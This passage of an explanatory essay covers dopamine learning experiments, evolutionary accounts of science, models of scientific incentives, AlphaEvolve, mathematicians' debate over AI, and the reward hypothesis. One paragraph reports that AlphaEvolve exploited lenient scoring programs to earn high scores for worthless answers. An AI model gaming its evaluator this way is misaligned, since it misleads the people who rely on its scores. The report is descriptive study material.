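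The first group started licking after tone A again within a few trials. The second group relearned the response about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of these mice never relearned it. In another group, the rewarded B trials came on separate days, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A, and still erased the memory. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which mice store the unrewarded period as a separate situation, because under those theories the original memory should already have been safe by then.

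The researchers also suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on the B trials. This protected the memory of A, as expected if revising the link requires dopamine at the time of the reward.

Jeong and colleagues reply to Qian and colleagues that mice may treat odours that precede the same reward as partly interchangeable. If every drop of water still follows some odour, a general link between odours and water survives and protects the response to odour A. Water that arrives without an odour weakens that general link too. Jeong and colleagues point to signs of this in Qian and colleagues' data, in which mice learned about odour C unusually quickly.

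This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR to fit a result the model had failed to predict. Qian and colleagues also had to choose suitable assumptions about the gaps between trials. The erasure experiments are better evidence for learning backwards, because their results followed from the model's central claim. Jeong and colleagues also applied the kind of neural network that Qian and colleagues had used, and it could not reproduce the difference in relearning speed between the first two groups.

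Burwell and colleagues removed the dip in dopamine that occurs when an expected reward fails to arrive. If the dip lowers the value of a cue, removing it should make animals slower to stop responding, but they stopped sooner.

### Ten times fewer rewards in the same time

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that developed ANCCR, challenged a more basic part of the theory. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and shortly afterwards got a drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600 seconds. Both trained for about an hour a day, so the first group had 50 pairings each day and the second had six. The researchers judged that a mouse had learned when it began licking between the tone and the sugar water.

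Mice with the short gap needed 94 pairings on average, and mice with the long gap needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared sooner than the licking, after 36 pairings in the short-gap group and 3.6 in the long-gap group, which is about the same ratio. The researchers then added groups with other gaps. The last column of the table is the number of pairings multiplied by the gap, a rough measure of total training time.

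| Gap between trials | Pairings per day | Pairings needed to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For gaps of 30 to 600 seconds between pairings, mice given a gap *n* times longer needed 1/*n* as many pairings to learn, so the total time barely changed. The rule failed for a gap of an hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings but the mice took 3.6.

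These results contradict the assumption that more pairings in a fixed time produce more learning. Most trial-based models treat the learning rate as a fixed setting. In the tone-and-juice example, each drop of juice closed half the gap between the estimate and the reward, no matter how long it had been since the last drop. A learner with a fixed rate should learn far more from 50 pairings in an hour than from six.

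Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with six trials a day at 60-second gaps learned slowly, so having few trials per day was not enough for fast learning. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help either. Adding other tones to the 600-second gaps didn't change how quickly mice learned. With two servings of chocolate milk in each long gap, mice learned in 12 pairings, slightly more than 8.8 but far fewer than the roughly 27 that the rule would predict if every kind of reward counted equally.

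The next experiment separated the time between rewards from the time between tones. Tones came every 60 seconds, but only half of them were followed by sugar, so rewards were about 120 seconds apart. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as the mice that got sugar after every tone, so the total time they took to learn was about the same. In a related experiment with electric shocks, mice needed a third as many shocks to learn when the shocks were three times as far apart.

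In ANCCR, the rule follows from how the model combines two kinds of information. It revises the backward link only when a reward arrives, but it continuously updates its estimates of how often tones and rewards occur. For the combination to make sense, both must cover the same stretch of past experience. If rewards become ten times rarer, each one must therefore change the backward link ten times as much.

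A temporal-difference model can imitate this if its learning rate depends on the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried this and got a closer fit, but the model still needed more total time to learn when rewards were further apart. They also object that the theory doesn't explain why the learning rate should change this way.

However, the main comparison used a version of temporal-difference learning that Qian and colleagues had already found unable to explain their results, and omitted the belief-based version that did explain them. Burke and colleagues' data are therefore strong evidence against a fixed amount of learning per trial, but weaker evidence that ANCCR is the right replacement.

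### A circuit that calculates the error

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, preprint, October 2025) traces the calculation to a loop between two types of neuron. The work came from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also carried out Qian and colleagues' study.

The researchers first replaced the reward with dopamine. After a particular odour, they used light to stimulate the endings of dopamine neurons in part of the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. With training, the neurons began to respond to the odour and responded less to the expected stimulation, and their activity dipped when the stimulation was omitted. The odour responses and the dips were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

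The odour also came to excite D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens more strongly. These cells, named after the type of dopamine receptor they carry, did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled V in the formula, an estimate of what was coming.

Next, the researchers activated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when D1 activity started and dipped when it stopped, so they were responding to changes in that activity. During steady D1 activity, dopamine settled slightly below its normal level. The formula also predicts this, since γV − V is −1 if V stays at 10 and γ is 0.9.

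Campbell and colleagues used these responses to estimate a discount of 0.53 per second, meaning that a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Earlier estimates from mice were 0.56 and about 0.9. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the balance between the burst and the later dip sets how strongly an animal prefers immediate rewards, but nobody has tested this in animals choosing between rewards.

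The preprint does not establish how the circuit produces the burst. D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, so activating them should quieten dopamine neurons. The researchers suspect that D1 neurons silence other inhibitory cells, which would release the dopamine neurons to fire. They also say that natural behaviour involves other circuits, and that it is still unclear how much ordinary learning this loop explains.

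Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the findings do not completely rule it out. Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, would like to see whether stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. This matters because in most of the experiments in this dispute, the mice got their water or sugar whatever they did, so the results concern how animals learn to *predict* rewards. The evidence that dopamine also changes what animals do comes mainly from other work, such as the experiments in which rats pressed a bar for stimulation.

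The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found may well be compatible with the results on spacing. It could subtract one estimate of value from the next while something else determines how much the brain changes after each reward. The circuit comes close to running one step of a published algorithm, but this doesn't settle which rule the brain uses to update values. If reinforcement learning means any learning from a reward signal, the brain does it under either theory.

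### Errors about things other than value

Some dopamine signals fit neither a single estimate of value nor a simple count of rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar size, even though an error about value alone should have been close to zero. In other experiments, dopamine contributed to learning without any reward, as when an animal learned that one neutral event follows another.

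Kendig and Bradfield (2022), in *Association learning*, discuss work showing that rats also need dopamine to learn about a neutral signal that comes after a reward. Such a signal can't help predict that reward, but learning about it could help an animal understand how events are related. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews this kind of learning, which involves more than learning value.

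There are two main ways to extend the theory. One is to suppose that different dopamine neurons carry errors about different kinds of reward, each with its own estimate of value. This would still be reinforcement learning, but with several reward signals. The other is to treat dopamine as a more general error signal that also covers facts about the world, such as which flavour will come next.

An error in predicting flavour can show the brain how to correct its prediction, which makes it closer to the instruction in supervised learning than to a reward. Schultz and colleagues had already seen that a single number might not be enough, because an animal that knew only that something good had happened might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory substantially or to abandon it.

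### What trains an animal and what it wants

Dopamine could train an animal without the animal wanting dopamine, because a signal can strengthen an action without being the action's goal, as with the two-button learner. The rats that press a bar that stimulates their dopamine pathways may want the stimulation, or the stimulation may simply strengthen whatever they did just before it, which was pressing the bar.

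Dopamine and behaviour also don't always change together. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine at the moment of reward, the mice went on drinking the sugar water as usual, although they learned differently from it. In two mice that got sugar after half of the tones, Burke and colleagues found that dopamine neurons learned to respond to the tone, but the mice never began to lick in advance. Neither result proves what a mouse wants, because drinking might be a reflex and a mouse that expects sugar may have no reason to lick early. Still, it would be a mistake to infer what an animal wants directly from its dopamine.

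The formula also doesn't specify where the reward comes from. A programmer training a Go program decides that a win is worth 1. An animal's brain has to determine how much a drop of sugar water is worth, and this varies with the animal's state and experience. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which making one food less desirable immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. Evolution presumably shaped how brains assign such values, and some theories tie these values to keeping the body in balance. But according to the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, quoted by Mesa, it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward.

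## Whether scientific theories are selected by reward

Scientists propose many more theories than they keep, and the ones they keep tend to predict well. Writers have compared this with natural selection since Darwin's lifetime. In 1880 the psychologist William James argued that new ideas arise by accident in an "excessively unstable human brain" and that the outside world then confirms or refutes them, as Stein and Lipton (1989) recount in *Where Guesses Come From*.

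Philosophers call the theory that grew out of this comparison evolutionary epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* divides it into two projects. The first is about how animals' senses and reasoning abilities evolved, which is mostly a question for biology. The second is about whether theories develop by a process like natural selection. If they do, something must score the theories, but no one necessarily receives that score as a reward.

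### Popper, Campbell and Hull

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjecture and refutation, in which scientists make bold guesses and then try to prove them wrong. Einstein's theory of general relativity, for example, implies that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation from Newton's theory suggests. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and could have refuted Einstein's theory, but did not. Popper said that Einstein and an amoeba both learn by trial and error, but that the amoeba dies with its mistakes, whereas Einstein looks for mistakes in his theories and can give up a theory that fails.

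Refutation is poor at credit assignment, because a failed prediction shows only that something is wrong with the theory, the measurements or the background assumptions, and scientists have to work out which. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet and found none, because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

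The psychologist Donald Campbell extended Popper's account beyond science. He used blind variation and selective retention to explain why organisms fit their environments, perceptions fit the objects around us, and scientific theories fit the world. Mutation is the standard example of blind variation.

Campbell thought that scientists use what they already know to screen new ideas, so they don't try them out completely at random. Principia Cybernetica Web describes what he called a vicarious selector, knowledge that survived earlier tests and now stands in for the environment. A chemist who knows that sodium reacts violently with water can reject a dangerous procedure without trying it. Campbell pictured a hierarchy of these selectors, each produced by earlier variation and selection.

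In *Science and Selection* (2001), David Hull, who helped write the strict definition of selection discussed earlier, applies a single analysis to evolution, immune responses, trained behaviour and science. In science, the replicators are beliefs, problems, solutions and data, which people copy from one another through books, journals and conversation. Scientists are the interactors, because they test these ideas against the world. Hull also proposes that scientists have a kind of inclusive fitness, since they can spread their own ideas by promoting the work of people who use them.

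### Guesses made to solve a problem

In *Against Evolutionary Epistemology*, Thagard (1980) called the similarities between species and theories superficial. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, but scientists devise hypotheses to solve particular problems. As Thagard put it, "theories have people trying to make them better". Scientists also choose between theories by standards they can state, such as how much a theory explains and how simply it does so, whereas bacteria in a flask multiply or die out without anyone applying a standard.

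Stein and Lipton try to answer the objection that scientists' guesses are guided. They admit that it looks serious, since an astronomer's new ideas are usually about astronomy. Part of their answer is that we don't see most of the failures. They illustrate this with an old swindle described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a con artist writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win its next match and half that it will lose. The con artist does the same before each later match, writing only to those who have received correct predictions so far. After five matches, 32 people have received five correct predictions and may well think the con artist can see the future. Scientists may similarly forget their discarded ideas, or never become conscious of them.

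But Stein and Lipton find it "wild" to suppose that Kepler reached the laws of planetary motion by hidden guesswork alone. Biologists face a similar problem with wings, which are too complex to have appeared in a single mutation, and reply that a half-wing may have been useful for something else, such as trapping insects. Stein and Lipton think that heuristics, or rules of thumb, have the same role in science as the half-wing has in evolution. A chemist puzzled by one compound starts from the explanations that worked for similar compounds. That habit restricts the chemist's guesses, but it was itself selected by earlier trials. It may have come from a still earlier habit, and so on back to a blind guess.

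Some heuristics may be innate. Other defenders of evolutionary epistemology had replied that natural selection produced these too, so they still come from blind variation. Stein and Lipton reject this reply because it would make the theory trivial. Even if people were born with every belief they would ever hold and never learned anything, their beliefs would still have come from blind mutation. Stein and Lipton argue instead that scientists acquire most of their heuristics, because these are specific to one field and change much faster than genes.

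This last argument doesn't establish their claim, because a heuristic need not have started as a blind guess. A chemist may learn it from a teacher or work it out from a theory. Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, doubts that learning works by blind variation and selective retention, and adds that cognitive psychology gives little support to the idea that thinking does. The argument is also hard to test, because they can attribute any sign of guidance in a guess to some earlier blind trial, even without evidence that the trial took place.

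According to Vecchi's *Epistemological Prospects of Evolutionary Models of the Growth of Knowledge*, Hull defended blindness in another way, by arguing that scientists have no foresight and so can't know that a hypothesis will succeed. That is true, but an uncertain guess can still be much better than chance, as a weather forecast is. Amundson treats this as a matter of degree: the greater an insightful hypothesis's chance of success relative to a random one's, the less selection explains science's success.

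Suppose a disease has a million possible explanations, one of which is correct. A researcher's training leads her to a shortlist of ten that includes it, and her experiments then pick it out. Her training has narrowed the field by a factor of 100,000, and her experiments have narrowed it by a factor of 10. Mutation in Lenski's flasks does no such narrowing, so only selection separates useful mutations from the rest. Nobody has measured these factors for real science, but Thagard's objection seems right for most everyday research.

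### Choosing and copying theories

Thagard's point about explicit standards is a weaker objection to the idea of selection. Pigeon breeders also choose by standards they can state, and Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders because their work was plainly selection. The standards do show that science involves aims. A scientist who drops a theory because it explains too little is trying to find a better explanation, and would change methods if the usual one stopped working.

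Sterelny (1994), in *Science and selection*, found other differences. Natural selection has trouble escaping local maxima, designs that any small change makes worse, even when a better design is only several changes away. Scientists can keep working on a worse theory for years if they think it will improve. Copernicus's system, for example, predicted the positions of planets about as badly as the one it eventually replaced. Sterelny adds that science progresses, whereas it may not make sense to say that evolution does. He also argues that the distinction between replicators and interactors fits science poorly.

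Heintz objects that variation and selection are separate in biology, where mutation is blind, but not in science. The knowledge that leads one scientist to an idea often leads others to accept it. For example, Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and it spread partly because it solved such problems.

Heintz also denies that scientific ideas spread by copying. A mathematician who presents Gödel's incompleteness theorem skips many steps, and listeners fill them in from what they already know. If they only copied what they heard, small errors would soon turn the proof into nonsense. Versions of a proof stay alike because people who understand it reconstruct it in similar ways. This account seems to describe teaching better than Hull's does, but it fits tables of measurements less well, because people do copy those.

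Both critics keep part of the evolutionary approach. Heintz still asks why some ideas become more common in a population of scientists. Sterelny defends a modest selective theory that explains how scientific communities are organised, and most of the useful work since then has been of this kind.

### Scientists as gamblers

In some models of science, scientists are the learners and theories are the options they can work on. These models use the bandit problem, named after slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler repeatedly chooses among several machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. Playing the machine that has done best so far earns money now, but trying another could reveal a better one, though it may cost money. A scientist choosing between two research methods is in much the same position.

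In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists who faced such a choice. Each scientist worked on whichever option currently seemed better, then used Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better option more often than groups where everyone saw everyone's results, but took longer.

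This happens because scientists who abandon an option stop collecting evidence about it. If the first few trials of a good new method go badly by chance and everyone hears about them, everyone may return to the old method and never discover the mistake. In a ring, some scientists don't hear about these results and keep testing the new method.

In later work, Zollman gives a real example. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea, which was correct, in the 1980s. Zollman found that stubborn scientists, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, can also protect a group from abandoning a correct idea too soon. According to Vecchi, Campbell had similarly suggested that resistance to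 contrary evidence looks irrational in one scientist but can be useful to science as a whole.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, as when there are few scientists, small samples and little difference between the options. In easier problems, sharing everything saves time without reducing accuracy.

The scientists in Zollman's model choose from a fixed list of theories, but in real science new theories keep appearing. Alexander (2013), in *Preferential attachment and the search for successful theories*, studied a bandit problem in which the options change over time. The learners used Roth-Erev reinforcement learning, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to its weight, and every payoff adds to the weight of the option that produced it. This method eventually finds the best option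 when the set is fixed, but Alexander showed that it can't do so in a reasonable time when new theories keep arriving.

For example, suppose a scientist has used an old theory 1,000 times and succeeded half the time, so its weight is about 500. A new theory that succeeds 80% of the time starts with a weight of 1, so the scientist will at first try it about once in 500 attempts. Each success adds only 1 to its weight, while the old theory's weight also keeps growing. If choices and successes exactly matched their expected rates, the new theory would catch up after about 50 million attempts.

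Forgetting helps a lot. If all the weights shrink by 1% after each attempt, the old theory's weight settles at about 50, however long its history. The new theory then catches up after about 700 attempts on average. But the new theory's weight shrinks too, so a scientist working alone may forget it before giving it a fair trial. Alexander found that learners succeed if they both discount the past and learn from one another by preferential attachment, which means favouring theories that already have many followers.

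Copying helps Alexander's learners because they are too slow to leave an old theory, and it speeds them up once a few people have had success with a new one. Zollman's learners instead abandon a good option too quickly, so communication harms them, and copying would make the problem worse. Which problem is greater probably varies by field.

### How selection for publications spreads poor methods

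The rewards in these models are successful results. Real scientists also get jobs and grants, often because of how much they publish. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, 2016) models what happens when publications determine which laboratories survive.

Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish positive results. Each has a level of effort, *e*, which stands for how carefully it works. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. If W is statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, the false-positive rate is:

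α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

A laboratory completes 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e) studies per round on average. Suppose that power is 80% and that one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory then compares with a careless one as follows:

| | Careful (e = 75) | Careless (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per round | 0.63 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Positive results per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

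The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much. In every round, an old laboratory closes and a productive one founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Over many rounds, effort falls to its minimum and most published findings are false. Careless methods spread because the laboratories that use them found more new ones, even though no laboratory in the model cheats or decides to take less care.

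Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times as much as it gained from a new publication. Effort still fell, but more slowly, because the most successful laboratories included careless ones that had not been checked.

They also looked for signs of this in reviews covering about 50 years of social and behavioural science. Studies had an average power of only 24% to detect small effects, and this did not improve over time. That fits the model, since low power is one mark of poor methods. But it doesn't confirm the model's mechanism, because power stayed low rather than falling, and scientists might neglect it simply because large samples are expensive.

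The outcome of selection in science depends heavily on what is rewarded. In a 2019 study, Smaldino and two colleagues modelled funders who set a minimum standard of rigour and then chose at random among the proposals that met it. In the model, this reduced false discoveries even though laboratories still competed to publish.

### Whether the reward is for truth or credit

A theory never receives a reward. Passing the eclipse test did not change general relativity, and the theory could not have improved itself if it had failed. Scientists can receive rewards, and what they learn depends on what they are rewarded for. The table applies the six questions to theories, to a scientist deciding what to work on, and to the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

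| Question | Theories | A scientist | Model laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Hypotheses, mostly guided by earlier knowledge | Which theory or method the scientist works on | How carefully they work |
| What scores it? | Tests and scientists' standards | Results and the credit they bring | Publications |
| What receives the score? | Scientists, never the theory | The scientist | Nothing that learns from it |
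| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | Scientists argue about which assumption failed | Through the scientist's memory of what worked | It doesn't; each laboratory's methods spread as a whole |
| What persists? | Texts, training and beliefs | Habits and expectations | The methods of productive laboratories |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Often the scientists who apply the standards | The scientist may aim at truth, credit or both | Nothing in the model |

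A real laboratory can belong in both of the last two columns. Its director may publish hastily to get a grant, or may care about accuracy but have learned hasty methods from a successful supervisor. The publication record would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it what the director wants.

Rewarding credit isn't always worse than rewarding truth. In 1990 Philip Kitcher argued that ambition can spread scientists across different approaches. Suppose ten biochemists all use a method with an 80% chance of solving a problem, and only one will get the credit. Each has an 8% chance of getting it. If one of them switches to a method with a 20% chance of working, and gets the credit half the time when both methods work, her chance rises to 12%. The group's chance of solving the problem also rises, from 80% to 84%, if nine people are as likely to succeed with the first method as ten.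 Ten scientists who each cared only about using the most promising method would all have stayed with the first one.

The standards for judging theories also change, partly because of the theories themselves. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described this in 1977 as a feedback loop. Scientists choose theories for qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and their experience with the theories they choose changes how they apply and weigh those qualities. Before the 17th century, for instance, only astronomers expected a theory to match exact measurements. The success of such theories helped spread the expectation to mechanics, and later to chemistry and parts of biology.

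Organisms do something similar when they alter the environment that selects them, as beavers do by building dams. In science, the effect can protect a theory from its rivals. Around 1900, biologists disagreed about whether evolution works on small, continuous differences or on larger jumps. Karl Pearson and other supporters of the continuous view studied inheritance with statistics, and their early successes made broad theories seem more valuable. This probably helped delay acceptance of Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance.

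Theories can influence the standards used to judge them, which makes their score less like the reward in a game of Go, where the way people play doesn't change what counts as a win. But this influence doesn't mean that theories determine their own standards. Pearson's side lost the argument about Mendel within a few years, as evidence from breeding experiments built up.

### AlphaEvolve and the human scorer

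In some AI systems, the likeness between discovery and selection is much closer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by evolution:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a large language model.
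3. The model suggests changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become the starting points for others.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and the best general method for such matrices, known since 1969, had taken 49. AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

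AlphaEvolve has variation, scoring and retention, and it copies programs exactly. Its variation isn't blind, though, because its language model was trained on a vast amount of human code and is shown which programs scored well. The results got worse when the developers replaced the stronger language model with a small one, and also when they stopped the system from building on its earlier programs. Guided guesses and selection therefore both contributed. The debate between Thagard and Campbell's defenders never had this sort of evidence.

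AlphaEvolve gives the language model the score as text but does not adjust the model's parameters in response, so it is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, is a straightforward case of reinforcement learning. It writes proofs in a formal language and trains its network on rewards from a program that checks them.

In AlphaEvolve, people choose the problem and write the program that scores the answers. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner reported on trying the system on 67 mathematical problems. It was very good at exploiting weaknesses in their scoring programs, such as being too lenient about approximate answers. When a high-scoring answer was worthless, the researchers had to notice this and write a stricter program. The system could judge an answer only by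 its score and the instructions it had been given.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Even a system that scored proofs perfectly might not measure how well they serve the purpose of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. By then AI could solve major open problems in many areas of the subject. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest.

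The signatories object to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage this process. Collas (2026) takes a similar view of mathematics, quoting the mathematician William Thurston's remark that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

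It made little difference whether mathematicians rewarded solutions or understanding as long as only people solved hard problems, and could do so only by finding new ideas. Similarly, if every dark speck in a pond is a fly, it makes little difference whether a frog there aims for specks or flies.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11 by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which always differ by 6. The attempt failed, but Gowers later understood such sequences much better for having discovered them. This supports the declaration's claim that people learn from working on problems whether or not they solve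 them.

Gowers disagrees that understanding is *the* goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to understand, and treat problems as a means to that. Others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as the means, so for them a solved problem is the goal itself rather than a proxy. This fairly corrects the declaration's account of what mathematicians want, but it doesn't settle whether mathematics as a whole would suffer if solutions stopped bringing new ideas.

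Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a stronger objection from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages. Nguyen compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a celebrated challenge and is now done by GPS. The comparison works well for people who only need to know whether a theorem is true, but less well for a student, who may need to struggle with a problem to learn how to think of new ones.

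The other response comes from Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who agrees that understanding matters more than results. Doğan points out that universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers for decades. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and wants the medallists to use their influence to change how the profession hires and rewards its members.

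## The hypothesis that all goals are rewards

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that we can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. This would include the goals of mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and of those who mainly want to understand them.

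If the hypothesis is right, the reinforcement learning framework applies to everything that has a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, and credits it with leading to many of the field's best-known results. But we can easily describe something as maximising a reward without saying anything informative about it.

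### One reward and many abilities

Sutton had proposed a way to describe goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored, makes the stronger claim that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment can produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it.

The main example is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger as low as possible. To do this for long, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence would then all serve one goal.

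The best argument in "Reward Is Enough" comes from Go. Researchers first studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had great difficulty combining the results. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, developed all these skills together and discovered new openings. Its only reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same method produced different skills in chess. This is good evidence that a simple reward can lead to many abilities that nobody specified. But AlphaZero's abilities did not come from the reward alone, because its designers also gave it the rules and a method of searching ahead.

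Silver and colleagues add that the choice of reward may matter little, because a squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would also need good eyesight and a good memory. If so, we can't work out an agent's reward from how capable it is.

The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* objects that the examples from nature mix two kinds of learner, evolution and the animal brain. If the learner is evolution and the reward is inclusive genetic fitness, the claim is trivial, because perception and language obviously evolved. If the learner is the brain, the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn in ways that no single reward controls.

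A single reward signal can't both teach a young songbird its song and motivate it to practise. To learn the song, the bird needs a higher reward the better it sings. But the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise, so practice should be most rewarding when the song is bad. According to the essay, evolution solved this by sending one signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and another to the part that chooses between practising and looking for food.

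Reward can also do harm if it trains perception. Suppose a camper hears a rustle, opens her eyes and sees a huge spider. If the fright changed every part of her brain that had led to it, she might learn to camp somewhere else, but she might also learn to keep her eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders.

A possible reply draws on AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), in which Sutton says that reward is enough to specify the problem, but not the solution. To solve it, an agent may need a model of the world, and presumably also several internal training signals. This accounts for the songbird, whose brain could use two signals to solve one overall problem. But the overall problem is then something like reproduction, and no bird receives its reproductive success as a reward.

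### When a preference can become a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on those histories. They then list five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
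- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

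The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent meets them exactly when it maximises expected utility, where utility is a single number for each outcome. These four already guarantee a kind of reward, because the agent could receive at each step the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history. But this reward might depend on the agent's whole history.

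Most algorithms need a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The utility *u* of a history then breaks up into its first step and the rest:

u(step, then rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(rest)

where r is the reward.

A museum has an east door and a west door, and a visitor wants to go in by one and out by the other. Her preference breaks the last condition because the exit she prefers depends on the door she came in by. In the formula, the reward for entering is the same whichever exit follows, so it cancels out when we compare the exits. If the west exit is better after one entrance, it can't be worse after the other, so no reward of this kind can express her goal.

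If the museum stamps her ticket with the door she came in by, her latest observation includes that fact, and a reward of 1 for leaving by the other door expresses the goal exactly. Many apparent counterexamples disappear once the agent's observations include enough about the past.

Goals with limits are harder to fit to the hypothesis. For example, a courier might want to deliver as many parcels as possible while damaging no more than one a day on average.

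| How the courier drives | Average deliveries per day | Average damaged parcels per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 2 |
| Normally | 18 | 1 |
| Slowly | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss each day: normally or slowly | 14 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss each day: fast or slowly | 20 | 1 |

The courier prefers driving normally to driving fast, because driving fast breaks the limit. But if a coin toss makes the courier drive slowly half the time, the courier prefers driving fast to driving normally on the other days. This reversal violates independence.

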